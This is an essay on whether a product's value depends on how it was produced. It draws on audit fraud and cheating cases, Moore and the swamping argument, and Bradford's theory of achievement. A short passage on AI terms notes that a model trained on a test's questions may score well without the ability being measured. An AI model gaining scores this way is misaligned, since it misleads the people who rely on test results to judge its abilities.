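# Does the value of a result depend on how it was produced? Judging people and AI systems by process or by outcome

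## The question and the distinctions it needs

People judge work by its results and by how it was done. These judgments usually agree, because careful methods tend to give good results. They differ when a poor method gives a good result or a good method gives a bad one. Philosophers discuss such cases when they ask what makes a thing valuable and what a person deserves credit for. Accountants, doctors and teachers encounter them when deciding whether to inspect results or methods. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, since they can reward a system for its answers or for the steps that led to them.

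Suppose a company owns forty buildings and asks two auditors to check its list of the buildings and the price it paid for each. They hand in identical reports, and every figure is correct. One auditor compared all forty entries with the deeds and purchase contracts. The other copied last year's report and changed the date. The copied report is correct only because the company bought and sold no buildings this year.

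The US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2024), found that staff at the audit firm BF Borgers had copied workpapers (the files in which auditors record what they checked) from earlier audits, changed the dates and passed them off as current work. The files recorded planning meetings that never took place. Without admitting or denying the findings, the firm and its owner agreed to pay a combined $14 million and to stop practising before the SEC permanently. The charges concerned the firm's methods and its false statements about them, and did not depend on any client's accounts being wrong.

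Audit reports in more than 500 company filings falsely stated that Borgers had followed the professional standards. A report containing that statement is partly false even if its figures are accurate. In the example, therefore, the two reports on the forty buildings are bare lists with no mention of method, so the documents are identical and only their histories differ.

### Three questions about the copied report

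Most people will feel that something is wrong with what the copying auditor did. That feeling combines three separate questions, about the report, the person and the future.

A bank that lends against the buildings will make the same loan whether it has the copied report or the checked one on file, so the two reports are worth the same to the bank, at least this year. This leaves open whether a thing's history can make it better or worse in some way that never affects its use.

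The copying auditor may deserve less credit, since credit does not depend only on the worth of the product. Suppose that next year the careful auditor works just as thoroughly, but the report is wrong because a skilled forger has planted a false deed among the papers. Few people would think less of the auditor. People disagree about what earns credit. One proposal comes from the philosopher Gwen Bradford, who describes an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes a product.

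Whether the company should hire the copying auditor again depends on what will happen next time, and the facts needed to judge that appear in neither report. If the company buys or sells a building in four years out of five, copying last year's list gives a correct report in one year out of five at best. Trust can also differ from credit. An auditor who is unusually good at spotting forged deeds may find the work easy, and on a view that ties credit to effort would deserve less of it than a slower colleague, but clients would still be glad to have the better auditor. A program that compares the list with the land registry might be more reliable than either of them, though hardly anyone would think it deserved praise.

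### Outcome, process and value

An outcome is the result of an activity, described without mention of how it came about, such as a report, an answer or a recovered patient. The process is the steps, methods and efforts that produced it. Someone who compares "a carefully checked report" with "a copied report" is not comparing outcomes, because both descriptions mention how the report was produced.

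Where process ends and outcome begins depends partly on the observer's point of view. The physician Avedis Donabedian set out the distinction for medicine in *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005, first published in 1966) and added that means and ends form an unbroken chain. A diagnosis is the outcome of an examination and also a step towards treatment. Health may be a means to something further. In an audit, the workpapers are the product of the checking and part of the process behind the report.

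A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* illustrates the difference by repeatedly asking why something is good. Helping people in need is good because their needs are met, and that is good perhaps because it gives them pleasure. At some point the only answer left is that the thing just is good, which means it has final value. An audit report seems to have instrumental value, since people want it for the decisions it lets them make.

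Many writers say "intrinsic" where they mean "final", and the difference matters when comparing two identical reports, one copied and one checked. Christine Korsgaard argued in *Two distinctions in goodness* (2012, first published in 1983) that philosophers had conflated the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness with the contrast between ends and means. In *A Distinction in Value* (1999), Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call a thing intrinsically valuable insofar as its value depends on its internal properties, and finally valuable if it is valuable as an end. How a report was produced is not one of its internal properties. If only internal properties could give a thing final value, the copied report and the checked report would have to be equal in final value. If, as Korsgaard holds, a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, then a report's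 history might affect its final value.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shortening a long chain of means that leads to one thing valuable for its own sake doesn't change the amount of value in the world, as long as nothing else at stake, including the skipped steps, is valuable for its own sake. Much of the philosophical disagreement about process is about whether that condition is met. Someone who thinks the copying auditor's route is worse in itself has to say what valuable thing the careful auditor's route contained.

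Something can also be good as a sign, which is neither final nor instrumental value. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of medical test results that indicate a patient is healthy. The results are good news, though they don't make the patient healthy. A correct report can likewise be a sign of a competent auditor, but anyone who takes the copied report that way will draw the wrong conclusion.

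### Four kinds of shortcut

A shortcut is a way of reaching an outcome that skips work the usual or intended method includes, whether or not a rule forbids skipping it. The term therefore covers some very different kinds of conduct.

Some shortcuts are more efficient methods. An auditor with a million invoices to verify tests a sample and infers from it how many errors the rest are likely to contain. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, has a standard for sampling, so auditors are allowed to leave most of the invoices unchecked. They can still sample badly. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026), a report on one of the largest audit firms, lists four citations of the sampling standard from the 2023 inspection, one from 2024 and none from 2025.

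A lucky guess also skips the work, but puts nothing in its place. For example, an auditor who has never visited a warehouse might guess that it holds 4,000 crates and happen to be right.

Unlike guessing, a forbidden method may be perfectly reliable. In early 2020, KPMG Australia (2021) discovered that staff had been sharing answers to an internal test on independence, the rules that keep auditors free of ties to the companies they audit. Although shared answers can be right every time, the firm reported itself to regulators and made its staff take a new test. The PCAOB censured the firm and fined it $450,000 (Ho, *U.S. Audit Regulator Disciplines KPMG Australia for Cheating by its Auditors*).

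The last kind is work handed to someone or something else. The Irish Times' *KPMG partner in Australia fined over using AI to pass AI test* (2026) reports that a partner at the same Australian firm had to pay A$10,000 and redo a test after uploading materials from a course on using AI to an AI platform to help answer the questions. The profession does not forbid delegation itself. Audit firms send some of their procedures to offshore service centres, and a PCAOB inspection team made those arrangements one of its main subjects in 2025.

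One case can fall under several of these headings. The KPMG partner delegated the answers, which was forbidden. The copying auditor broke professional rules and was also lucky. An objection to a shortcut may therefore be to the luck, the broken rule or the missing work, and one of these objections can be valid when another is not.

### Terms from artificial intelligence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines the AI terms needed here. A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks such as translating or summarising. An AI agent is a system that uses tools and acts on its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web, to pursue a goal with little or no human oversight. Reinforcement learning trains a model by reward. A scoring procedure rates the model's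 outputs, and training makes higher-rated outputs more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can come from an objective check, such as whether a proof is correct.

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues call this text a chain of thought, and it is also known as a reasoning trace. Developers can score this text as well as the answer, so they can choose between outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on final answers, and process supervision, which gives feedback on each step. A model can also resemble the copying auditor. If its training text included a test's questions, it may score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. Researchers call this problem data contamination.

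### Why evaluators have to choose

Evaluators need to choose between judging the result and judging the method mainly because both are hard to see in full. Donabedian listed several problems with judging medical care by its outcomes. Outcomes can take decades to appear, too late for anyone who needs an appraisal now. Many things besides the doctor's care affect whether a patient recovers, and a poor outcome does not reveal which part of the care was at fault. He still regarded outcomes as "the ultimate validators" of medical care, and meant these points as reasons to use them with discernment. Another problem, not on his list, is that some results are easy to fake. For example, passing the independence test was no evidence of knowledge in anyone who already had the answers.

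Judging by process also has problems. The evaluator usually works from records, which can be incomplete or untrue. Donabedian cites a hospital whose pathologist reported overgrowth of the womb lining in 60 to 65 per cent of the tissue samples from one common operation, when the true figure was between five and eight per cent. In the BF Borgers case, the record of the process was forged. Evaluators can avoid relying on records by watching doctors at work, but doctors who know that a colleague is watching may change what they do, and Donabedian called measuring that effect an unsolved problem.

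Inspection is also expensive, so inspectors check only part of the work. In 2025 the PCAOB reviewed portions of 64 KPMG audits. In eight of them it found what it calls unsupported opinions, meaning that the auditors had approved a company's accounts or its financial controls without enough evidence. It classed none of the eight opinions as incorrect. These are milder versions of the copying auditor's case, because the opinions may well be true despite the thin evidence. Inspectors often cannot find out whether such an opinion is true, because they see only the auditor's files and what the company published.

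The Center for Audit Quality, which speaks for the audit industry, stresses that weak audit evidence seldom goes with wrong accounts. Of the 312 audits that the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, one led a company to restate its figures. The industry has an interest in that reading, and companies restate their figures only after somebody finds an error, so the count leaves out undetected errors. Still, the figure is a fair reason not to treat a defect in the process as proof of a bad result.

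Outsiders can also doubt the process check. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) tracks the share of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms. The share was 26 per cent in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025, when the earlier trend would have given 14 to 17 per cent. A drop that large is very unlikely to be chance. The auditors may have become much more thorough, but the post suspects that the inspections became more lenient after a change of government brought the PCAOB a nearly new board and a smaller budget. It admits that this is speculation. The PCAOB cautions that it picks a different mix of audits each year and that its results are not necessarily comparable over time. The law keeps the inspection process confidential, so the public cannot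 tell which explanation is right. The post recommends that the firms' clients ask their auditors for the draft findings and compare them with the published ones.

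## Whether a product's origin can make the product itself better

If the checked audit report is a better report than the copied one, it must be better because of its history. Philosophers have argued for over a century about whether a thing's history can make it better. Their examples are mostly everyday things, such as a pen, a dress or a cup of coffee.

### Moore's isolation test

In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the British philosopher G. E. Moore proposed a test for whether a thing is good in itself. We imagine that it exists "in absolute isolation", with nothing else in the world, and ask whether its existence would still be good. Money fails the test because it would buy nothing in an empty world. Moore also used similar reasoning against hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good in itself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they would have to prefer a world containing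 only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, which Moore found absurd.

In 1922 Moore added the principle that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its internal properties, so two things exactly alike must have the same intrinsic value. *A Distinction in Value* counts a thing's relations to its own parts as internal, such as a car's having four seats, but not its relations to anything else, such as the car's once having been driven by a film star.

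The principle rules out both a report's history and its correctness as sources of intrinsic value. The forty prices are correct because of what the company paid, and a world that contained only the list would have no buildings for it to be right about. *The Value of Knowledge* (2011), a handout for a Harvard philosophy course, makes the same point about beliefs. What makes them true usually lies outside them, so true beliefs do not in general have intrinsic value. Someone who thinks a report's worth depends on its correctness but not on its history therefore needs a reason other than Moore's.

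### The coat, the pen and the dress

Other philosophers have looked for things that are valuable for their own sake because of their history or their place in people's lives. Miles Tucker collects the three best-known examples in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*.

Korsgaard's example is a mink coat. Nobody would care about coats if people did not feel the cold, so the coat's value depends on something outside it. Yet people who want a mink coat will not swap it for a warmer plastic parka, and they may list it with travel and peace of mind among the things they have always wanted. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen with which Abraham Lincoln signed the Emancipation Proclamation, the order that declared slaves in the rebel states free. Although the pen is no longer needed, Kagan suggests that the world would lose something of value if it were gone. The third example, from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen,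 is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana.

The coat is the least clear of the three examples. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that the "source" of a thing's value can mean two things. In their chess example, a move is legal because of where the pieces stand, but also because people agreed on the rules. Similarly, a coat may be valuable because it is soft and also because people desire soft things. If people want it only for its softness, Moore's principle still holds, because softness is an internal property. The coat is a counterexample only if its usefulness is part of what makes it worth having for its own sake. The pen and the dress don't have this problem, because an identical pen from the same shop would have none of the value Kagan has in mind.

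Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen accept that a wish for a connection with Diana may explain how an admirer came to value her dress, but they deny that this makes the dress merely a means to that connection. They compare the dress with a wilderness that humans have never touched, which people can go on valuing even if they could never visit it.

Followers of Moore can also reply that what is valuable is the state of affairs that Diana's dress exists, rather than the dress itself. Having belonged to Diana is external to the dress but internal to that state of affairs, so the state's value depends only on its internal properties, as Moore required. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reverses the order of explanation. If it is good that the wilderness exists, they argue, that is because the wilderness is valuable. They also doubt that anyone can identify the right state, which might be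 that the dress exists, that it continues to exist, or only that nobody wilfully destroys it. In their view, the reply appeals to people who assume that valuing something always means preferring or promoting it, which one can do only with states of affairs. But people also cherish, protect and admire things. They note that Kagan seems to believe the reply might well succeed.

This technical dispute affects how the two reports compare. Someone who places the value in states of affairs can say that it is better for a company to have had its buildings checked and still agree that the two reports are equally good, because the checking doesn't improve the report itself.

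Tucker goes further and argues that the examples fail by the standards of the people who use them. On one common account, a thing has final value only if it does not owe its value to the value of something else. Kagan says that the pen owes most or all of its final value to its role as an instrument. But an instrument owes its value to the good it brings about, so on this account the pen cannot have final value. The coat fails in the same way, since its value depends partly on keeping out the cold. Defenders of the dress example say that the dress is valuable simply because Diana owned it. Tucker replies that the dress would have a different value if Diana had been a villain, so it must owe its value to the value of her life.

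Two other accounts of final value give the same result. One requires that it be fitting to care about the thing for its own sake, and the other that the thing add directly to the value of the world. The pen meets each requirement only through something else. A defender could relax the first account and allow final value to derive partly, but not wholly, from other things. Tucker answers that a knife's usefulness also depends partly on its own shape, so ordinary tools would pass the relaxed test too.

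Tucker's explanation is that the pen, the dress and the coat have sentimental value, meaning the power to stir the feelings of particular people. This value exists only for those people, and it is neither value as a means nor value as an end. Lincoln's pen looks like an exception because it moves so many people.

The argument is persuasive wherever one thing gets its value from another good thing. It does not cover every case, and Tucker concedes that it is unclear how to apply it to a forest "untouched by human hands". But a carefully checked report is more like the pen than the forest. The natural reasons to value careful checking are that it catches errors or that it shows the auditor was conscientious. Either way, the report would get its extra value from something else that is good.

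### Perfect copies

Art is a harder test, because a painting seems to matter for how it looks. Suppose a forger copies a gallery's painting so exactly that no instrument can tell the two apart, and a thief swaps them. On Moore's principle, the copy is exactly as good in itself as the original. Most people would say the gallery has lost the painting. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer some support for that reaction. They say people may value an original for its own sake partly because of its causal relation to the artist, which no copy has.

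Visitors may be reacting partly to the lie. The gallery can test this by labeling the copy as a copy. Many visitors would probably still rather see the original, so dishonesty does not explain the whole reaction. Market price does not explain the preference either, because collectors pay more for originals only if they already prefer them.

The painter solved problems whose solutions the copyist only had to reproduce, but admiration for that achievement doesn't explain the preference for the original, because a visitor who knows the story can admire the painter just as much in front of the copy. The remaining explanation is the wish to be near the canvas that the painter touched. That wish is much like the feeling people have about Diana's dress, and Tucker's explanation fits it well.

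Few people think the origin of a list of building prices makes the list itself better. A bank wants a list it can rely on when lending against the buildings. A museum of accountancy, however, might want the list that a famous auditor drew up by hand, and it would be right to turn down a photocopy.

### The swamping argument

For things that people want to use, the most developed debate concerns knowledge. In Plato's dialogue *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge should be worth more than true belief, since a traveller who merely believes, correctly, that a certain road leads to the Greek town of Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows it. Plato's answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, was that knowledge is "tied down". A traveller with a mere belief may lose confidence and turn back if the road at first seems to run the wrong way,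 while one who knows the road keeps going.

The modern debate grew out of reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process, one that mostly yields true beliefs. Linda Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), compared such a process to an espresso machine. A reliable machine is good because espresso is good, while a tap that drips reliably is not good, because dripping isn't. But a good espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine, and an unreliable gardener doesn't make a beautiful garden less beautiful. Zagzebski concluded that a true belief gains no value from having a reliable source.

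Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, sets out the reasoning in steps, which in slightly simpler words are these:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, and a thing already has that good, the property adds no value to the thing.
2. Coming from a reliable process is valuable in a belief only as a means to the belief's being true.
3. So a true belief from a reliable process is no more valuable than any other true belief.
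4. Knowledge is true belief from a reliable process.
5. So knowledge is no more valuable than true belief.

Philosophers call this the swamping argument, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability. Many reject step 4, reliabilism, because they cannot accept step 5. Only the first three steps matter for the worth of a product. If "report" replaces "belief" and "correct" replaces "true", step 3 becomes the claim that the checked report is worth no more than the copied one.

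Pritchard suggests testing the intuition by asking whether anyone would pay more for one of two identical, equally delicious cups of coffee because it came from a reliable machine. The argument is about cups whose quality is already settled. People who feel inclined to say yes may be thinking of ordinary life, where they have to choose a cup before tasting it and the machine's reliability is an excellent reason to choose one over the other.

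Step 2 tacitly assumes that origin matters only as a means to a good product. The Harvard handout *The Value of Knowledge* points out that this is not true of everything, since a book may be worth more because it came off a Gutenberg press. So the argument depends on veritism, the view that, where knowledge is concerned, only true belief is valuable for its own sake and only false belief is bad for its own sake. Pritchard takes veritism to be the argument's real target, because the same reasoning applies to anything people value as a means to truth, including good evidence. Pritchard also thinks that veritists can accept the result, because it shows only that knowledge is no better than true belief as far as truth goes, and knowledge may still have practical advantages.

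The matching premise for audits is that clients care about checking only because it makes reports correct. This is plausible for the bank but false for the museum of accountancy. Moore's principle could not explain why a report's correctness counts and its history does not. The premise does explain this for the bank, which wants the report for its correctness.

Zagzebski also makes a stronger claim, that a cause does not automatically pass its value on to its effect. If the espresso machine were valuable apart from the coffee it makes, or even deserved credit for the coffee, the coffee would still taste the same. This claim does not depend on swamping, since coming from a good machine does not improve a bad cup of coffee either.

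J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis argue against step 1. They say that if a means adds no value once the goal is reached, it should also add none once the goal is missed. Since every belief is either true or false, good evidence would then never add value to any belief, which they find unacceptable. A defender of step 1 might accept that conclusion. Evidence is useful to people who do not yet know whether a belief is true, but it need not make the belief itself more valuable once its truth is settled.

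Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, raise a different problem about how far the idea behind step 1 applies. Someone who owns a lump of gold and a bank certificate for that gold is no richer than someone who owns just the gold, since counting both would count the same value twice. But a thousand dollars plus a lottery ticket with a ten per cent chance of another thousand is better than a thousand dollars alone, by a hundred dollars on average. The ticket, like the certificate, is valuable only as a means to something else, but it can lead to money its owner does not yet have. A reliable process might add value in the same way.

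### The next cup

Goldman and Olsson build their main defence of reliabilism on this possibility. They give no figures, but some are easy to supply. Two equally good cups of espresso stand on a table. One came from machine A, which makes a good cup 90 per cent of the time, and the other from machine B, which manages it 40 per cent of the time. If the drinker goes back to the same machine tomorrow, the chances of another good cup are:

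P(next cup good | good cup from A) = 0.9

P(next cup good | good cup from B) = 0.4

Over the next ten cups, A will make nine good ones on average and B four. The gap can grow when success depends on getting several things right in a row. In Olsson's *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009), a traveller must choose correctly at three junctions to reach Larissa, and a local guide gets the first one right. If each answer is independent, a guide who is right 90 per cent of the time has an 81 per cent chance (0.9 × 0.9) of getting the other two right, while a guide who is right 40 per cent of the time has a 16 per cent chance. A traveller who learns that the first answer was a lucky guess therefore has good reason to look for another guide.

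The advantage depends on the same kind of problem coming up again, the same method being available, the person using it, and the method staying reliable. Suppose the drinker has only an even chance of using the same machine tomorrow, and otherwise goes to a café where 60 per cent of the cups are good. The chance of a good cup is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 75 per cent for the person who drank from A, and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50 per cent for the person who drank from B. The gap halves from 50 percentage points to 25, and it disappears if both machines break down overnight. Goldman and Olsson accept this. They claim only that knowledge is normally more valuable than true belief, much as birds normally fly although birds with oil on their feathers do not.

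Pritchard replies that they attribute the value to the wrong thing. A machine that will make good coffee tomorrow is worth having, but that doesn't make today's cup any better. The Harvard handout adds two comparisons. A cup of coffee does not become more valuable by standing five feet from a Vermeer, even though the two together are worth a great deal. A cash-machine receipt showing a balance of a million dollars makes it more likely that the money is there, but does not cause it to be there. Carter and Rupert, in *Epistemic Value in the Subpersonal Vale*, similarly regard a belief's reliable origin as only a sign that the believer has a good tool.

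The figures support these critics. If machine A makes a bad cup today, the chance of a good one tomorrow is still 0.9. Someone at a workshop raised the corresponding objection about false beliefs with Olsson, who answered that a true belief has its own value on top of what it indicates about the future. That is correct, but it means that the 0.9 adds the same amount whether today's cup is good or bad, as one would expect if that number measured the value of having the machine.

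Jonathan Kvanvig, in *The Swamping Problem Redux*, traces the problem to the fact that value is not always additive, so combining two valuable things does not guarantee a more valuable whole. In Kvanvig's best-known example, someone who wants chocolate finds two accurate lists, one of shops that sell chocolate and one of shops that both sell it and are likely to sell it. The second list is no more useful than the first. Olsson objects that the example leaves out the future by design. A person who found a shop through a reliable website will probably use that website again, and next week's chocolate is a separate good, like the lottery winnings.

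Olsson has a point, but his defence concedes what matters most for the worth of a product, which is that a reliable source may not make a belief itself more valuable. He claims instead that the whole state, belief and source together, is more valuable because it indicates that more true beliefs are on the way. He calls this indicator value, the value that a thing has as a good sign. In an earlier paper, *Reliabilism, Stability, and the Value of Knowledge* (2007), Olsson saw no clear reason to treat either the product or the whole state as the more fundamental thing to evaluate. He may be right, but anyone who asks whether the cup is better is asking about the product, and Olsson and his critics need not disagree about that.

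Goldman prefers another reply, based on psychology. People first value good motives because they tend to lead to good actions, and later come to value them independently, so that a kind act from a kind motive seems better than the same act from a selfish one. Reliable ways of forming beliefs might gain independent value in the same way. Not every useful thing gains such value. Goldman and Olsson themselves say that relief from a headache is no better for having come from an aspirin. Pritchard answers with the example of a miser, who first values money for what it buys and later loves it for itself. The miser really does value money this way, but is wrong to. If only truth matters in the end, a person who values reliability even where it makes no difference to truth is making a similar mistake.

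The comparison with coffee breaks down in one respect because, as Olsson notes, a false belief can undermine an earlier true one, whereas a bad espresso has no effect on the one before it. Suppose a driver follows an unreliable navigation system that is right at the first junction but later sends the car down a dead end. The driver now doubts everything the system has said, including the correct advice, and may turn back. True beliefs from reliable sources tend to last longer, which makes them more useful on a long journey. This is close to Plato's own answer. The argument assumes that people remember where their beliefs came from, and Carter and Rupert doubt that they do so precisely enough. For instance, a swimmer may remember an underwater sighting only as something they saw, and never notice that eyesight is unreliable below the surface.

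What happened to the driver's belief can also happen to a report. If the copying auditor's list is wrong next year and the company finds out why, the bank will stop relying on this year's list too, even though every figure in it is correct. If the checked list came under the same suspicion, the bank could keep relying on it, because the auditor can use the deeds to show where each figure came from. The checked list is therefore more useful in the long run, but only if somebody becomes suspicious.

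### Knowledge as success through ability

Ernest Sosa and John Greco defend the value of knowledge by appealing to the knower's skill. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they count an archer's hit as an achievement only if it comes about through skill, and they hold that achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not. (Bradford's theory of achievement also requires difficulty.) If one gust of wind blows a skilful shot off course and another happens to blow it back, the hit is not an achievement, because it was due to luck. On this account, knowledge is an achievement too, because the knower reaches the truth through skill.

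Berit Brogaard uses the example of Princess Diana's dress to explain how the ability behind a belief could make the belief better. According to Brogaard, Zagzebski's espresso argument relies on Moore's idea that things with the same internal properties have the same value. But if a dress can be worth more because of who owned it, a true belief can be worth more because it came from an ability that is valuable in itself. The same difficulty arises in both debates, because a belief that gets its extra value from a valuable ability has exactly the kind of derived value that Tucker says cannot be final. Brogaard's defence therefore depends on whether the dress example is sound.

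Zagzebski also thinks that a person who knows something deserves credit for getting to the truth, but she explains the extra value without using the dress example. She proposes that a belief belongs to a person as an act does, and is not a product in the way that coffee is the product of a machine. An act can be better because it comes from a good motive, and a belief can be better because it comes from a love of truth. The Harvard handout notes that even the claim about acts is controversial. Some philosophers deny that motives affect whether an act is right, and others say that a good motive improves only the combination of act and motive.

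Knowledge may also not always be an achievement. A visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower and gets correct directions. The visitor then seems to know the way, but most of the credit belongs to the passer-by. Conversely, luck may prevent some achievements from being knowledge. Suppose an archer hits a target that happens to be the only one on the range without an invisible force field in front of it. The hit still seems to be an achievement. A driver who looks at the only real barn in a district full of fake barn fronts is in a similar position, but until recently many philosophers denied that the driver knows it is a barn. In one study, however, over 80 per cent of participants said that the driver does know. These cases are evidence against equating knowledge with achievement, but they don't undermine the claim that success through ability is good.

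### The checked list and the copied list

Even if that claim is true, it does not make the checked report a better document. Only the careful auditor knows that the forty prices are correct. If such knowledge is valuable for its own sake, the copying auditor missed something of value by not checking. But that value is in the auditor's knowledge, not in the list in the bank's file. The list is separate from the auditor, as espresso is separate from the machine, and Zagzebski's remedy works only when the product is not separate from its source.

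The careful auditor's work may also have had other results. The auditor now knows where the deeds are and can answer a question about building 17. A company may well pay for these results, but adding their value to the list as well would count it twice.

The case for calling the checked list a better list is therefore weak. It requires the list to have the kind of value that Diana's dress is supposed to have, and even if the dress has it, few people see an audit report that way. Two correct, identical lists serve the bank equally well this year, however they were made. But the bank does not know that both lists are correct. If the company buys or sells buildings in most years, a copied list will usually be wrong, and a bank that has to choose between the lists before anyone has verified them should pay much more for the checked one.

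## Achievement, effort and difficulty

Checking may be worth doing for its own sake, even though it does not make a correct list of building prices any better. If so, the careful auditor's work has a value that the copying auditor's work lacks. Gwen Bradford has developed the most detailed theory of this kind of value, and much of the recent debate about achievement is a response to it.

### Bradford's definition

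Bradford argues in *Achievement* that every achievement has a process that leads to a product. The product can be something separate, such as a novel, or the activity itself, such as a musical performance. An acorn's growth into an oak is also a process that leads to a product, but it isn't an achievement, so Bradford adds two conditions, difficulty and competence.

Difficulty explains why tying one's shoelaces is normally no achievement but can be one for a person with one arm. The competence requirement excludes people who work hard and succeed despite a hopelessly confused idea of what they are doing. Bradford does not require a method that reliably succeeds, because luck plays a part in many real achievements, such as the development of penicillin. The achiever only has to understand the work well enough to deserve the credit. Von Kriegstein (2016) explains in *Review of Gwen Bradford*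 that this means having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions bring about the product. Building a robot requires more such beliefs than tying a shoe. Bradford rejects Sosa and Greco's view that knowledge can itself be an achievement, because competence already involves knowledge and the definition would therefore be circular.

Bradford measures difficulty by effort, and counts only effort above a certain intensity. Otherwise a task that took very little effort could become more difficult than an hour of extreme exertion if it went on long enough. In Bradford's account, complexity matters only because complex tasks usually take effort. A conversation in one's native language is easy even though it is complex, and holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is simple but difficult.

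On this definition, the copying auditor achieved nothing, because changing a date is easy and the auditor did not know whether the prices were still right. The careful auditor was competent, but comparing forty entries with forty deeds may be tedious rather than difficult for someone who has done it for years. In that case, Bradford's theory would not count it as an achievement either.

### Everest by helicopter

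On what Bradford calls the Simple Product View, an achievement is worth exactly as much as its product. This view fits a cure for cancer well but fits mountaineering poorly, because merely being at the top of Mount Everest has little value. A helicopter could take a passenger to the same spot, so if only the spot mattered, climbing would be wasted effort.

A defender of the view can say that the climb is itself the valuable product, but must then explain what is good about it. Hirji (2018) reports in *Not Always Worth the Effort* that Bradford expects any explanation, whether in terms of tenacity, strength or courage, to ultimately depend on the climb's difficulty.

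Bradford's other main example compares two novelists whose books are equally good. Smith has the usual mixture of frustrating and enjoyable days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog while writing, struggles with his mental health and finds the work agonising. Bradford thinks Jones's achievement is clearly greater. Since the cases differ only in how difficult the writing was, she concludes that difficulty itself adds value.

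*The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) recounts Bradford's reply to the suspicion that people want difficulty only for what it brings. She imagines a utopia where people get everything they need at the touch of a button and a pill cures boredom, and she expects that they would still invent challenges for themselves. Hobbies offer some real-world evidence, since people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better. Hardly anyone takes up washing clothes on a washboard, which is also difficult, but Bradford does not claim that people should make their lives harder at every opportunity. Achievement is one good among many, and there are better achievements to spend the time on.

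Hobbies are fairly weak evidence, because home bakers may simply like kneading dough. Everest is a better example, because some climbers are cold and miserable for most of the way up, yet few of them would accept a lift to the summit.

### Will and reason

Difficulty is an odd thing to value, since people mostly try to avoid it. Bradford explains its value through perfectionism, a theory going back to Aristotle that says it is good for human beings to exercise their most characteristic capacities. Perfectionists have nearly always counted reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Competent work exercises reason, and difficult work exercises the will because it takes effort. An achievement exercises both in a single process, which Bradford considers more valuable than exercising them separately, for example by holding up a heavy rock and then solving a puzzle.

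Von Kriegstein doubts that everyone who accepts the will as a central human capacity would agree on what it means to exercise it well. Readers of Kant might expect it to mean choosing what morality requires. Bradford takes it to mean engaging in something difficult, and she likens the idea to Nietzsche's will to power.

Bradford defines the essential value of an achievement as the value that comes from exercising will and reason together. A useful product adds to the achievement's overall value, but not to its essential value. Hirji gives the example of two songwriters, Taylor and Katy, who try equally hard and both write the best songs they can. Taylor is much more talented, so Taylor's songs are beautiful and Katy's are dull. On Bradford's theory, the two achievements have the same essential value. Likewise, a child's solution to a simple equation can have as much essential value as a mathematician's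 discovery of a new proof, provided they make the same effort.

It also follows that wicked projects can have essential value. Bradford accepts that an art heist can be an achievement, and the same would be true of the forged deed that fooled the careful auditor. She thinks that the harm and its deliberate pursuit count against the achievement but don't cancel what was good in the process. Pritchard's *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) offers two ways of handling such cases. Perhaps achievements are valuable by nature but with exceptions, much as tigers are fierce although some are tame. Or perhaps a wicked achievement keeps its value but other considerations override it, as the need to save a child's life could justify burning a Turner painting. Neither option implies that the forger should have gone ahead.

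### Obstacles outside the work

Hirji's main objection uses an example adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are siblings in Elizabethan England, equally gifted and passionate about poetry. William goes to grammar school and has the freedom and money to pursue writing in London. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores, discourages her from writing and marries her off young against her will. She learns what she can from her brother's books and writes some middling sonnets on scraps of paper, while William's works become classics.

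On Bradford's theory, Judith's achievement has more essential value than William's if she had to try harder. It even has more than it would have had if her life had been easier and her poems much better. Hirji finds this hard to accept, particularly from a perfectionist, who thinks it is good for people to develop their capacities. It seems more natural to say that injustice kept Judith from achieving what she could have.

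Bradford told Hirji in conversation that intuitions may not be a reliable guide to essential value. William's achievement could seem greater because his poems have enriched readers for generations, which adds to its overall value but not its essential value. Bradford could also stand by the verdict. Writing any sonnets in Judith's position took remarkable determination, and people who rank her below William may be overlooking the obstacles she faced.

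Hirji then changes the example so that the siblings make equal efforts. William spends his on drafting and revising. Judith spends much of hers finding time to write and persuading herself that writing is not a silly distraction for a woman. William's difficulties are intrinsic to writing poetry, whereas most of Judith's are extrinsic to it. His achievement is creative and hers is largely psychological, but a theory that measures only effort cannot distinguish them.

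Bradford's replies deal fairly well with the original example, since her theory does not make the injustice good on balance. But they do not deal with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic difficulty. An auditor with a toothache has to try harder to check deeds than a colleague without one, and may deserve sympathy or even admiration, but has not done a greater piece of auditing.

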